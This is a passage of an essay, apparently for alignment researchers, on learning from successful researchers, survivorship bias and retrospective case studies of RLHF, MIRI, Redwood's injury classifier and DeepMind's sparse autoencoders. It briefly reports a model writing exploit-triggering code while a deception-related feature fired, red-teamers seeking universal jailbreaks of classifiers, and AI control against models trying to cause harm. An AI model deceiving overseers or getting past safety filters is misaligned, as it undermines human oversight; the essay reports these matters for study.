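The more serious difference is in the feedback. A wheel takes under half a minute to reach the bottom, its speed is a single number that everyone can see, and the laws of physics don't change from one student to the next. Under those conditions, copying can improve a design because people keep only the changes that help.

*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* describes contests in which entrants could reuse each other's code. Only 3.8% of entries contained at least 50% new lines, and half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the current leader's. An alignment team trying to lower the rate at which a model cheats on a fixed set of tasks is in a similar position, and could sensibly start from the best existing method.

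A researcher may choose an agenda only a few times in a career and wait years to find out whether the choice was right. If the result is good, many other things will have changed in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how much the choice contributed.

Imitation can also fail because the work changes. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses manioc, a plant that people prepare by a series of steps whose purpose they often don't know. Copying the steps works as long as the situation stays the same, but if the materials or tools change, the copier needs to know what each step was for to adapt it. Alignment researchers get new models to study every few months, so they often need to know the reasons too.

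The top two entries in the tournament had a formula for dealing with old information:

expected reward = w(1 − p)ⁱ + m[1 − (1 − p)ⁱ]

Here w is the behaviour's value when the agent last learned about it, i is the number of rounds since then, p is the chance that the value changes in any one round, and m is the average value of all behaviours. As the information gets older, the agent assumes the behaviour's value is closer to average.

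If a habit's value has a 1% chance of changing each year, a 40-year-old observation that it works keeps 67% of its original weight. At 10% a year, it keeps 1.5%. The 1% rate is probably closer for advice about being honest with yourself, and the 10% rate is probably closer for advice about running experiments on computers.

### Hamming's lunch table

The best-known research advice of about that age is "You and Your Research", a 1986 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming. Hamming spent most of his career at Bell Labs, where he invented error-correcting codes. He also spent years trying to work out what separated colleagues who did great work from those who might have done, which makes him more careful than people who look only at the successful.

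In his most famous story, Hamming ate lunch with the chemists and asked them what the important problems in their field were. Later he asked which important problems they were working on, and then why they were working on something else. They soon stopped welcoming him. But months later one of them, Dave McCall, told him that he had thought about the question all summer and that it had been worthwhile, even though he hadn't changed his research. McCall went on to head his department and join the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming said he never heard of the others at the table again.

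The story has a comparison group, but it is weak evidence that the question helped. McCall said the question did not change what he worked on, so it did not help him in the most obvious way. And a chemist who spends a summer on an awkward question from a colleague at lunch was probably thoughtful already.

Hamming noticed that people who worked with their office doors open tended to do more important work in the long run, though people with closed doors got more done in the short run. He admitted that he couldn't show whether the door caused the difference, since a closed door might only be a sign of a closed mind. If so, copying the habit of keeping the door open would not help much.

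Hamming also considered a problem important only if you had some way to attack it, which people who repeat his question tend to forget. Time travel and antigravity did not qualify, however much a solution would matter. An alignment researcher who ignores this condition will pick the hardest problem they can find, when following all of Hamming's advice might mean leaving that problem alone until they have an idea for attacking it.

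### Learning taste from very few results

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, addressed the shortage of feedback in a 2025 series of posts, while discussing research taste. By this he means the judgement behind open-ended decisions, such as which problem to choose, which odd result to follow up and which experiment to run next. A researcher may need months to find out whether a project was a good idea, and even then the answer is noisy, whereas a programmer finds out within minutes whether code runs.

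Nanda therefore suggests first learning the skills that have quick feedback, and getting more out of each slow result. One of his methods is to predict what a mentor will say before asking, then look into any difference. This produces far more data than project outcomes alone. Someone who starts two projects a year will see at most ten outcomes in five years. If they also predict their mentor's opinion once a week, they will have checked about 250 predictions in that time.

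The catch is that those 250 answers are opinions. A student who learns to predict a mentor perfectly has also learned the mentor's mistakes, and will not find out which ones they are until the slow results arrive. (Whether experienced researchers' ideas also help automated researchers is easier to find out, because people can run that experiment many times.)

Derex and colleagues measured how strongly an inherited idea can influence people, even when they get quick and accurate feedback. They gave 160 people a theory about the wheel, which was correct for some, half right for others and misleading for the rest, and gave another 40 people no theory. Everyone then had five attempts with the real wheel. Afterwards, 30% of the people given the misleading theory wrote down that theory, while nobody in the group given no theory did. The people given the misleading theory had tried about as many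 different designs as everyone else, but mostly of the kind it recommended.

The same experiment is also good evidence for having a mentor who is right. Of the people who received the correct theory, 45% stated it at the end, while nobody in the group without a theory worked it out in five attempts. So learning a mentor's taste is a gamble on whether the mentor is right, and it's safer where the mentor has had quick feedback. For example, an experienced interpretability researcher has probably debugged hundreds of experiments but has seen very few agendas through to the end.

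### Do professors' habits cause discoveries or careers?

A forum post urged alignment researchers to consider copying successful professors. Its author thought that these professors concentrate on one big idea, protect their time, know many possible collaborators and promote their work well. The author acknowledged relying on personal observation at quite a few American universities, and roughly defined success as being a professor at a top-ten university and doing research that the author considered good.

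The author also guessed that the successful professors were at least two standard deviations better at focusing and at selling their work than equally intelligent people who had not become successful professors. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a gap of two standard deviations would put the average professor ahead of about 98% of the other group. That is a very large difference to estimate from memory, especially for someone who already knew who had succeeded.

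One critic replied that universities may pick people who work on fashionable topics, bring in grants and get into famous journals. The critic said that many researchers manage their time well and network energetically but never get tenure. The critic also blamed the pursuit of prestige for part of the replication crisis, in which many published findings did not hold up when other scientists repeated the studies.

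When the critic asked earlier whether any study backed the list, the author compared it to copying athletes. Someone who noticed that top athletes sleep well, warm up, avoid junk food and have a good sports doctor could sensibly copy the sleep and the diet without waiting for a causal study, and ignore the doctor. This is a fair defence of copying in general, but it works because people already know a good deal about how sleep and food affect the body, and nobody knows nearly as much about how devotion to one idea affects discoveries.

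The two found that they really disagreed about how similar academic success is to good alignment research. The author knew the usual complaints about academia but thought that the people at the top had mostly got there through the quality of their research. If so, a trait they share is some evidence of what good research takes. The critic thought that academia and alignment research had quite different goals, so the same trait might only help with academic bureaucracy.

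The critic has the stronger argument. The author suspected that these traits are common among professors because people without them don't survive in academia. That filter would make the traits common among professors even if selling your work had never led to a discovery. Many professors may also have become good at selling their work after years of writing grant applications, in which case their success came before the skill.

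The case for networking is stronger than the case for the other traits because the author explained how it would help. Acquaintances are more likely than strangers to agree to collaborate, and collaboration can improve research. The habit may still need adapting. The critic pointed out that in a company, knowing an executive who influences the product can be just as useful.

### A formula and its counterexamples

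A second forum dispute began when someone finishing a doctorate in AI governance posted a formula for early-career success. The author advised newcomers to act like start-up founders by assuming that 80–100% of their ideas are bad, writing down at least ten, asking someone senior to rank the best few, and changing direction when people show real interest in something.

The author had followed this formula. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, the author spent a day collecting AI researchers' annoyed tweets about it. Colleagues were surprisingly excited, and the tweets grew into a case study for the author's doctorate. But the author also described a later paper whose idea got a lukewarm response, though the draft got an enthusiastic one. Someone following the formula strictly might have dropped the paper before drafting it.

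One critic doubted that any such formula exists. The critic thought this one was good for getting the attention of senior people, which suits a field with established problems. But the best work by young alignment researchers, the critic thought, came from curiosity and from ignoring authority. The critic's examples were John Wentworth's posts and the 2019 mesa-optimisers paper by Evan Hubinger and several colleagues, which describes how training could produce a model that pursues goals of its own.

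A defender of the formula replied that the mesa-optimisers paper fits it rather well, because its junior authors had talked a lot with researchers at MIRI and elsewhere. The defender said Wentworth might be a real counterexample if he counted as junior when he wrote the posts.

When both sides can cite the same paper as support, the advice is too vague for examples to show whether it works. Nearly every good paper by a young researcher involved some curiosity and some conversations with older people. To test the advice, you would have to define beforehand what counts as following it, then count the people who followed it and failed, as well as those who followed their curiosity and failed. Neither side had these counts.

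They did discuss a survey. The defender predicted that over 80% of people finishing a doctorate in AI at Berkeley would call their first ideas significantly worse than their later ones. The critic thought it would be better to ask whether they wished they had spent more time on senior people's ideas and less on their own. The defender agreed that this was closer to the right question, but pointed out that many students defer too much throughout their doctorate, and could say so even if the advice were right for beginners.

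The critic's more interesting worry was that training changes the taste people use to answer. The critic suspected that for decades, young physicists who were curious about the foundations of quantum mechanics were told it wasn't a serious topic, and came to agree. The defender called this a just-so story. Whether or not this happened in physics, graduates who look back on their early ideas judge them with the taste their supervisors gave them, so their answers can't show whether the new taste is better.

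Another commenter recalled an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told newcomers to trust their intuitions, because good intuitions should be followed and people with bad ones won't be good researchers anyway. The commenter thought Hinton's experience was badly affected by selection. People whose stubborn intuitions about other methods turned out wrong don't get asked for advice. Hinton's argument also depends on bad intuitions staying bad, but the commenter thought most people can retrain theirs a lot in about three years.

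### Asking the people who left

In *Beware survivorship bias in scientific careers advice*, Hemprich-Bennett, Rabaiotti and Kennedy, two postdoctoral researchers in biology and a lecturer in learning and teaching, want people to talk to those who left science as well as those who stayed. They say that much of their own success came from luck and circumstances that careers advice never mentions. Rabaiotti got to write a book about animal flatulence because of an unplanned Twitter hashtag, and the money from the book later paid for a six-month break after her doctorate. Taking a break is common advice, but most students don't have income from a book to pay for one.

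Emma Kennedy had to leave English literature because she couldn't afford to stay in insecure, badly paid teaching jobs. Someone who asked only the remaining literature scholars how to succeed might be told to put up with low pay for a few years, and would be unlikely to hear how many people tried that and ran out of money. The three also describe a cycle in which people who could afford to work long hours for little pay advise others to do the same, those who can't afford it leave, and the next set of advisers has the same blind spot.

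Their piece is based on experience rather than a survey, but its argument is convincing. It applies easily to alignment, where somebody living on short grants needs savings or a tolerant family. An independent researcher's advice to quit your job and think for a year may be excellent for people who can afford a year without pay.

Talking to five leavers will usually show whether a habit you are thinking of copying was common among people who left. If half of all leavers had the habit, the chance that five picked at random would all lack it is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Five conversations won't give a precise figure, and the five leavers who are easiest to find may not be typical.

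Explanations from people who left need as much care as those from people who succeeded. People tend to credit their success to good habits and blame their departure on bad luck. Some also leave for reasons unrelated to failure, as Garriga-Alonso did when he decided that more speculative alignment work had become pointless. The best approach is to ask those who left and those who stayed the same questions about what they did each week, before asking either group why things turned out as they did.

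It also helps to find out why a project failed. *Negative observational learning* reports an experiment in which there were no underlying principles to discover, so a failed design taught people little about designs nobody had tried. Its title suggests that learning from failures may play only a limited part in technological progress, but the paper allows that it could matter more where people can work out general principles. For example, if a researcher explains that a project failed because they couldn't tell whether the model had recognised the test, others could avoid several projects with the same flaw instead of just that one.

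### Five questions about a copied habit

Before copying a habit, you can ask whether people who failed had it too, whether it came before the success, and whether there is a plausible way for it to help. You can also ask whether the successful person's situation was like yours, and whether you can try the habit with little time or effort.

One piece of advice is to write down ten project ideas and have someone senior rank them. Nobody seems to know how many unsuccessful researchers did this, so we can't compare them with the successful ones. People do it before they have succeeded at anything, so it probably isn't a result of success. It could plausibly help, because a senior researcher will know about existing work that a newcomer has missed. The advice may not fit your situation, since it comes from AI governance and assumes that you know someone senior who will read the list. But it is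 worth trying, because it takes you an afternoon and them perhaps 15 minutes, and you can ignore the ranking if it seems wrong.

There is much less reason to copy researchers who devoted a decade to one idea. Many others have probably done the same without success, and we don't hear about them. Those who succeeded may have had the freedom to do it only because an early result went well. The practice could plausibly help, since deep knowledge takes time, but only if the idea is good. A tenured professor can also survive a wasted decade more easily than a researcher living on one-year grants. Trying the practice in full takes years, although you could work on the idea for three months and decide in advance what result would make you stop.

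The last question often matters most. In the example with ten habits, reducing the downside of each from 1 unit to 0.1 makes copying them all worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that they caused the success, instead of 50%. A weak reason is enough to justify keeping your office door open, but not quitting your job.

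## Retrospective case studies of alignment agendas

Trying out an alignment agenda takes years, so it makes sense to look closely at what happened to earlier ones before starting. In a retrospective case study, researchers follow a single agenda from its start and try to work out what caused what. There is no control group, so the evidence has to come from the details of the case.

### How one case can support a causal claim

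Political scientists, who often have to explain a single war or revolution, call the method process tracing. They make a dated timeline of the events, list the rival explanations, and look for evidence they would expect under one explanation but not another. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly each piece of evidence favors one explanation over a rival, as it did for the weekly mentor meetings.

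Suppose somebody claims that a safety team's research made a product possible, while a rival explanation is that the product team would have managed just as well without it. Each explanation starts with a 50% probability. If the claim is true, the chance that the records show the research came before the product is, say, 95%. If the rival explanation is true, that chance is still, say, 80%. Finding that the research came first therefore raises the claim's probability only to 54%, while finding that it came later lowers it to 20%. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this a hoop test, because an explanation must pass it to survive but gains little by passing.

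His smoking-gun test is the reverse. Suppose that if the claim is true, you have a 20% chance of finding an old email in which the product team admits that every other method failed, and if the claim is false, you have a 2% chance. Finding the email raises the claim's probability from 50% to 91%. Not finding it lowers the probability only to 45%, because people rarely write such things down.

These probabilities are invented, and in a real case two honest people could choose very different ones. Several pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Three people who heard a story from the same colleague are closer to one witness than to three.

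### From a safety project to ChatGPT

The most disputed case in alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers.

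In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) says he first wrote about RLHF in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him to use real people straight away. He hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more ambitious oversight method by the end of that year, but both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

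Geoffrey Irving's team finished the first language-model version in 2019. The team refined the method in a follow-up paper until it seemed ready for products, and some members began that work. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over. In early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and by January analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users.

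The dates rule out the idea that OpenAI built RLHF as a commercial technique and later called it safety research, because Christiano was writing about it as an alignment method years before there was a chatbot to sell. The dates are consistent with the opposite account, that a safety project made ChatGPT possible, but they would look much the same if OpenAI could have built an equally successful chatbot without RLHF.

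### Christiano's defence and Habryka's objections

Christiano published his defence of RLHF eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. He argues that RLHF helps safety because researchers can't do much about the harder alignment problems until somebody has tried the basic solution. Debate and similar proposals use the same techniques, since they also have to learn a reward from an expensive human overseer. Researchers also learn more, in his view, by building RLHF and watching what happens than by arguing about how it will eventually fail. He doesn't think every improvement to RLHF counts as alignment progress, and wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure.

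Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't very important commercially, since imitation worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in 2017–2020 and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

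Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He also pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline, except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Habryka put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which makes his point a little stronger.

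But his claim about the only difference is too simple, because ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which was considerably better than the original GPT-3. Christiano gave more weight to ChatGPT being a conversational assistant that anybody could easily use, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become.

Christiano and Habryka disagree about what would have happened if nobody had developed RLHF for safety reasons. Christiano thinks OpenAI could have trained a chatbot on examples of good conversations, with a very similar effect. Habryka thinks this would have been much more painful, especially stopping the chatbot from saying controversial things. They also disagree about how soon somebody else would have built RLHF. Christiano thinks John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have built it or something equally good. Habryka replies that Schulman cared about safety too,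 and might have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation.

### The small model that beat GPT-3

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the people OpenAI hired to rate answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, cites this result against Christiano in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers helped to advance AI capabilities.

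In the famous comparison, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no supervised fine-tuning. Ngo mistakenly says that the larger model did have it, which would make it very hard to believe that supervised learning was nearly as good as RLHF. The figure he refers to does plot how often people preferred each model to a supervised 175-billion-parameter model, but its caption gives the 1.3-billion result against GPT-3 itself. The comparison is therefore between RLHF and no fine-tuning at all, which isn't what Christiano and Habryka disagree about.

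The figure does include the relevant comparison, between RLHF and supervised models of the same size. The RLHF models did better, but their lead over the supervised models was smaller than their lead over plain GPT-3. So RLHF added something in 2022, and Christiano's "nearly as well" may be a bit generous to imitation, but the gain was worth far less than a hundredfold increase in size.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task. The odds fell from about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, so the better prompt closed about half the gap on a logarithmic scale. This gives some support to Christiano's view that hackier methods can do a lot.

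Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, told Ngo that the result was probably overfitted, because the raters were judging a model trained to please raters. OpenAI also tried people who had supplied no training data and found that they had similar preferences, which answers part of this objection. Ngo first wrote that her point didn't change much. He later conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down", and said his main claim was that Christiano's arguments looked suspect, partly because he left this result out. But Christiano had a good reason to leave it out, since the result doesn't test supervised fine-tuning. The original post's failure to mention ChatGPT is harder to explain, because the post was about the commercial effects of RLHF.

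### Two models and a badly behaved chatbot

Settling the argument would take two copies of the same model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with RLHF. OpenAI came close to providing them in 2022. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest.

Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* raised problems with this comparison. OpenAI had warned that different models might have different training data, so RLHF may not have been the only change. Commenters' impressions also varied. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with poor results, and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying.

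One commenter disputed what counts as RLHF, arguing that imitating only the answers people rate highly is already a form of reinforcement learning. If so, both models learned from human feedback, and comparing them does little to show what would have happened without it.

Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, provided a better test when it began behaving aggressively towards users in February 2023. He believed Sydney was made with the next best method after RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". Ngo uses the same example. But in the 2023 discussion, the idea that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was based on guesses by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A commenter on Christiano's post also noticed that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. You would expect this difference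 if Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly.

One commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones. This would explain why Christiano saw a small difference on ordinary tasks while Habryka saw one large enough to separate a viable product from an embarrassing one. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers, so average ratings could understate RLHF's commercial importance. This seems the best reason in the exchange to think Christiano's estimate was too low.

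### From billions of dollars to weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He argued that if Habryka gave every important product and decision that much credit, the effects would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment.

He later corrected this himself, because it is the squares of independent effects that add up. If investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter gave the example of a company with two essential founders. Each can truthfully say that the company wouldn't exist without them, so their counterfactual impacts add up to twice the company's impact. Pointing out that other people also caused something therefore doesn't refute a claim that a particular person caused it.

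Once Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%, Christiano was probably happy to agree. Christiano estimated that launching ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by 1–4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into general AI than most investment does and worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

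Those estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least 4–8 weeks on his figures. Christiano guessed a few days for his own work. Their estimates differ roughly tenfold, mostly because they disagree about what supervised learning could have done.

### Ngo's history of the three companies

Ngo thinks the problem goes well beyond RLHF. In an earlier 2026 post, he summarised the alignment community's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities. He now argues that alignment researchers helped three leading companies push towards human-level AI "under the banner of safety".

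At OpenAI, Amodei justified scaling up language models partly by saying that safety researchers needed a model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, reasoning that models would be more honest if they could look things up. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team at the time described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

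His evidence from DeepMind is stronger because it allows a comparison of the lab before and after Irving arrived. In 2018 and 2019, the only language work he recalls there involved characters in game-like environments, and senior staff paid little attention to GPT-2. Then Irving joined from OpenAI and persuaded colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 Irving helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said that he expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This is evidence against the idea that any competent lab would have built a chatbot with RLHF at once. But OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, which might have changed minds at DeepMind even if Irving had never joined.

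Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo complains that the company's researchers were building an assistant so that they would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing assistant safer.

Alignment researchers were deeply involved in all three companies' ChatGPT-like systems in 2022. Ngo argues that this undermines the excuse that someone else would have done the work, because that person was usually another alignment researcher with the same excuse. This is a good argument, but it is better evidence about who did the work than about what would have happened without them. A company with a team already working on RLHF has little reason to start another. To find out how quickly people outside alignment would have developed RLHF, you would need a leading lab with no alignment researchers and no knowledge of ChatGPT, and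 none existed after November 2022.

Ngo is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls pessimization, can't be trusted with great power. He also thinks many of them were rationalising what they wanted to do anyway. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

### The replies to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, agreed that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable in many of Ngo's examples. But he thought Ngo had treated the benefits as close to zero without arguing for this. Marks said today's models could be worse in several ways. They could be much more willing to cause havoc, reason without producing text that people can read, or be useless for tasks with no easily checked answer, including safety research.

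Marks also thinks it was right to start with RLHF. If researchers had gone straight to debate and got good results, they couldn't have told whether the debate had helped or the human ratings alone had produced those results. Ngo replied that many things have gone better than expected, but mostly through luck, and that weighing up the benefits would require counterfactual judgements that nobody can make reliably. But whether alignment researchers sped up AI is also a counterfactual question, so he can't reject such judgements about the benefits while relying on them for the acceleration.

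A commenter called Lukas made the related objection that many of the people Ngo criticises believed other benefits outweighed the harm of speeding up AI. Lukas argued that to show they failed by their own standards, you have to estimate how large that harm was. Ngo answered that he was mainly accusing them of rationalising, and that some arguments are bad enough to reveal it. Lukas accepted that this could be shown in principle, but wasn't convinced that Christiano's post was an example.

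They also disputed what "pessimization" means. Lukas thought it should mean leaving alignment worse off than if the community had done nothing, and he doubted that this had happened. Another commenter, Tom, thought it plausible that alignment would be further along at today's level of AI capability if safety researchers had refused all capabilities work. Both could be right, because they compare the real world with different alternatives.

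The sharpest factual disagreement is about what RLHF led to. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified it as a first step towards better oversight, but Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, neither of which went far. Christiano had expected debate and related methods to start working on fairly small models, and admits he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Marks still has a team working on oversight, so "never" is too strong. But a funder can learn from the delay that if an agenda's first step is profitable, companies will pay for it whether or not anyone takes the next one, much as in Wentworth's story of Bob and his tangible results.

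### MIRI's research push

In the remaining cases, the researchers themselves reported disappointing results, so there is less argument about whether the work fell short, but it is still hard to tell why.

MIRI began a research push in 2017 and described it publicly in 2018. It hoped to find new foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the start, instead of trying to make sense of neural networks afterwards. It hired engineers and decided to keep most of its results secret, in case they helped others build dangerous AI. Ngo, who is hard on almost everyone else, gives MIRI credit for the secrecy because it meant giving up attention and prestige.

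In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the push had largely failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its senior researchers, no longer had enough hope in the push to make it their main focus, and hadn't decided what to do instead. By early 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

The approach may have been impossible, or it may have needed more people or another ten years. Secrecy may also have hurt it, since outsiders couldn't point out mistakes or build on partial results. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, because the records that might help are unpublished. For the same reason, later work has hardly changed the verdict.

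The verdict covers only part of MIRI's theoretical work. Ngo thinks that agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers that MIRI had pursued for longer, is "going great", and he names Scott Garrabrant among the people making important progress. Marks suspects that Ngo is overconfident in his ability to recognise progress there. Another retrospective is unlikely to settle this long-standing disagreement about what counts as progress.

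### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2021, Redwood Research set out to build a system that would continue short stories without ever describing somebody getting injured. A language model wrote possible continuations, and a classifier rejected any that seemed to contain an injury. Redwood then used adversarial training, in which people search for examples that fool the classifier and developers train it on those examples. The researchers hoped to learn from this test case how to make an AI system almost perfectly reliable at avoiding one kind of disaster.

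The first report, in May 2022, sounded fairly positive. After adversarial training, contractors took 26 minutes to find a failure with a special tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The training did not harm the classifier's performance on ordinary text.

By September Redwood had said that the tone of its first report was too positive for such weak results. The goal had been a system with no failures that anybody could find, and doubling the time needed to find one from 13 minutes to 26 fell far short of that. The classifier still failed on some randomly chosen examples, and some of its failures were blatant. The numbers were the same in both reports, but anyone who read only the first would have come away with a much better impression of the agenda.

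Redwood acknowledged in its review that poor choices in its own training process could explain the result, and it didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training can't work. The review is unusually useful because this explanation faults the researchers instead of their method. Redwood later became better known for AI control, which looks for ways to use AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The failed project may have contributed to that change, but the fact that it came first isn't enough to show that it did.

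Later work makes the approach look better than Redwood's project did. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that people had spent over 3,000 hours trying to get past a system of classifiers guarding one of its models. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests, and somebody found a universal jailbreak for a more practical version in a public challenge. Anthropic's task and methods were different, so this doesn't prove that Redwood could have succeeded, but anyone who had read the 2022 result as proof that such filters were a dead end would have given up too early.

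### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret. In 2024 the team released hundreds of them for other researchers to use. The team hoped SAEs would reveal the concepts a model really uses, and that researchers could then use those concepts to monitor it.

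To find out whether SAEs were useful, the team tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that weren't in the training data. They compared the SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. In March 2025 the team reported that the probes did better. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

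The team gave SAE research a lower priority and said that the field had probably invested too much in it, though it had found SAEs fairly helpful for spotting problems in datasets. By the end of 2025 it was arguing for a more pragmatic kind of interpretability, in which researchers start from a safety problem and try the simplest method that might solve it.

This is the clearest of the self-assessments because it includes a comparison. A report that SAEs detected harmful requests fairly well would have sounded encouraging if nobody had tried the simpler method of training a probe. But the test is narrow, because it only covers a case where researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples to train a probe on. SAEs are supposed to be most useful when researchers don't know what to look for.

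Later evidence is mixed. A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that Anthropic had used interpretability when assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that in Claude Mythos Preview a feature representing concealed or deceptive actions had become active while the model wrote a line of code that set off an exploit. Another commenter offered to bet at 90% that people would look back and agree that no technique of this period came close to tracking deception reliably. Both comments could be right if interpretability occasionally gives a useful warning but does not detect deception reliably. DeepMind's result is still a reason to use a probe instead of an SAE when a probe will do, but it did not test every use of SAEs.

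### Who writes the history, and what gets left out

Hindsight affects even careful authors. Ngo had thought of RLHF as a bet that went badly in a predictable way. He then learned that Yudkowsky, who is not optimistic about OpenAI, had praised one of the early RLHF papers. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards seeing RLHF as "a reasonable bet at the time" that only looks bad now. Another commenter clarified that Yudkowsky had mainly liked how the researchers measured what happens when a model optimises too hard for its reward, which makes the evidence weaker. Still, the praise was recorded at the time, and a few more such records would help more than another year of argument about what everyone must have known. Stephen Casper's predictions about SAEs are useful because he wrote them down before the results came in.

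Memory is a poor guide to what researchers predicted. Habryka recalled Christiano telling him years earlier that RLHF was unlikely to have a large commercial effect, but said he might be misremembering. Christiano remembered believing that somebody would certainly develop RLHF sooner or later. These claims are compatible, but they lead to quite different judgements of how well Christiano predicted what happened.

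Publishing a case study lets witnesses correct it. Ngo criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with scale. Commenters then produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and that Amodei might have opposed publishing it at all. Ngo withdrew the claim, admitting that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei was the paper's senior author.

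Nearly everyone in these disputes also has something at stake. Christiano is judging his own work, and Marks is defending the kind of work he does now. Ngo left OpenAI and is promoting a different approach to research, and one commenter suggested that his contrarian essays had brought him plenty of status too. Their views are still worth considering because they know things that outsiders don't, but statements against their own interests deserve extra weight, such as Christiano's admission about debate or Redwood's about its first report.

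Decisions not to do something are the hardest to study. Jan Kulveit, who works with ACS, a research group in Prague, recalled that at its first retreat, in early 2023, members discussed several ideas that would have made language models more capable, including giving them scratchpads for reasoning. They deliberately published none of these ideas and worked on other things. ACS then had trouble raising money and keeping people, and as Kulveit says, "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". A history based on papers and products will overstate how often alignment researchers sped up AI, because it will miss almost all of those who held back.

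Some failures are also better documented than others. MIRI, Redwood and DeepMind all had staff to write up what went wrong and readers who wanted to know. A student whose first project fails usually has neither, and may be applying for another grant. Funders could fill some of this gap by asking every grantee for a page on what they expected, what happened and what else might explain the result, and by paying for that page even if the project was abandoned.

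## Grant reviews, alumni surveys and publication counts

A page from every grantee would also help outsiders, who often find nothing when they look up an old grant. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) tried to find out what had become of 23 of the fund's grantees.

### What became of 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes small grants to people who hope to protect humanity's long-term future, often from AI. Sempere reviewed $803,650 of grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He excluded five other grants because of conflicts of interest. For each grant he reviewed, he briefly searched Google and two forums, then judged how the project had gone.

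| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

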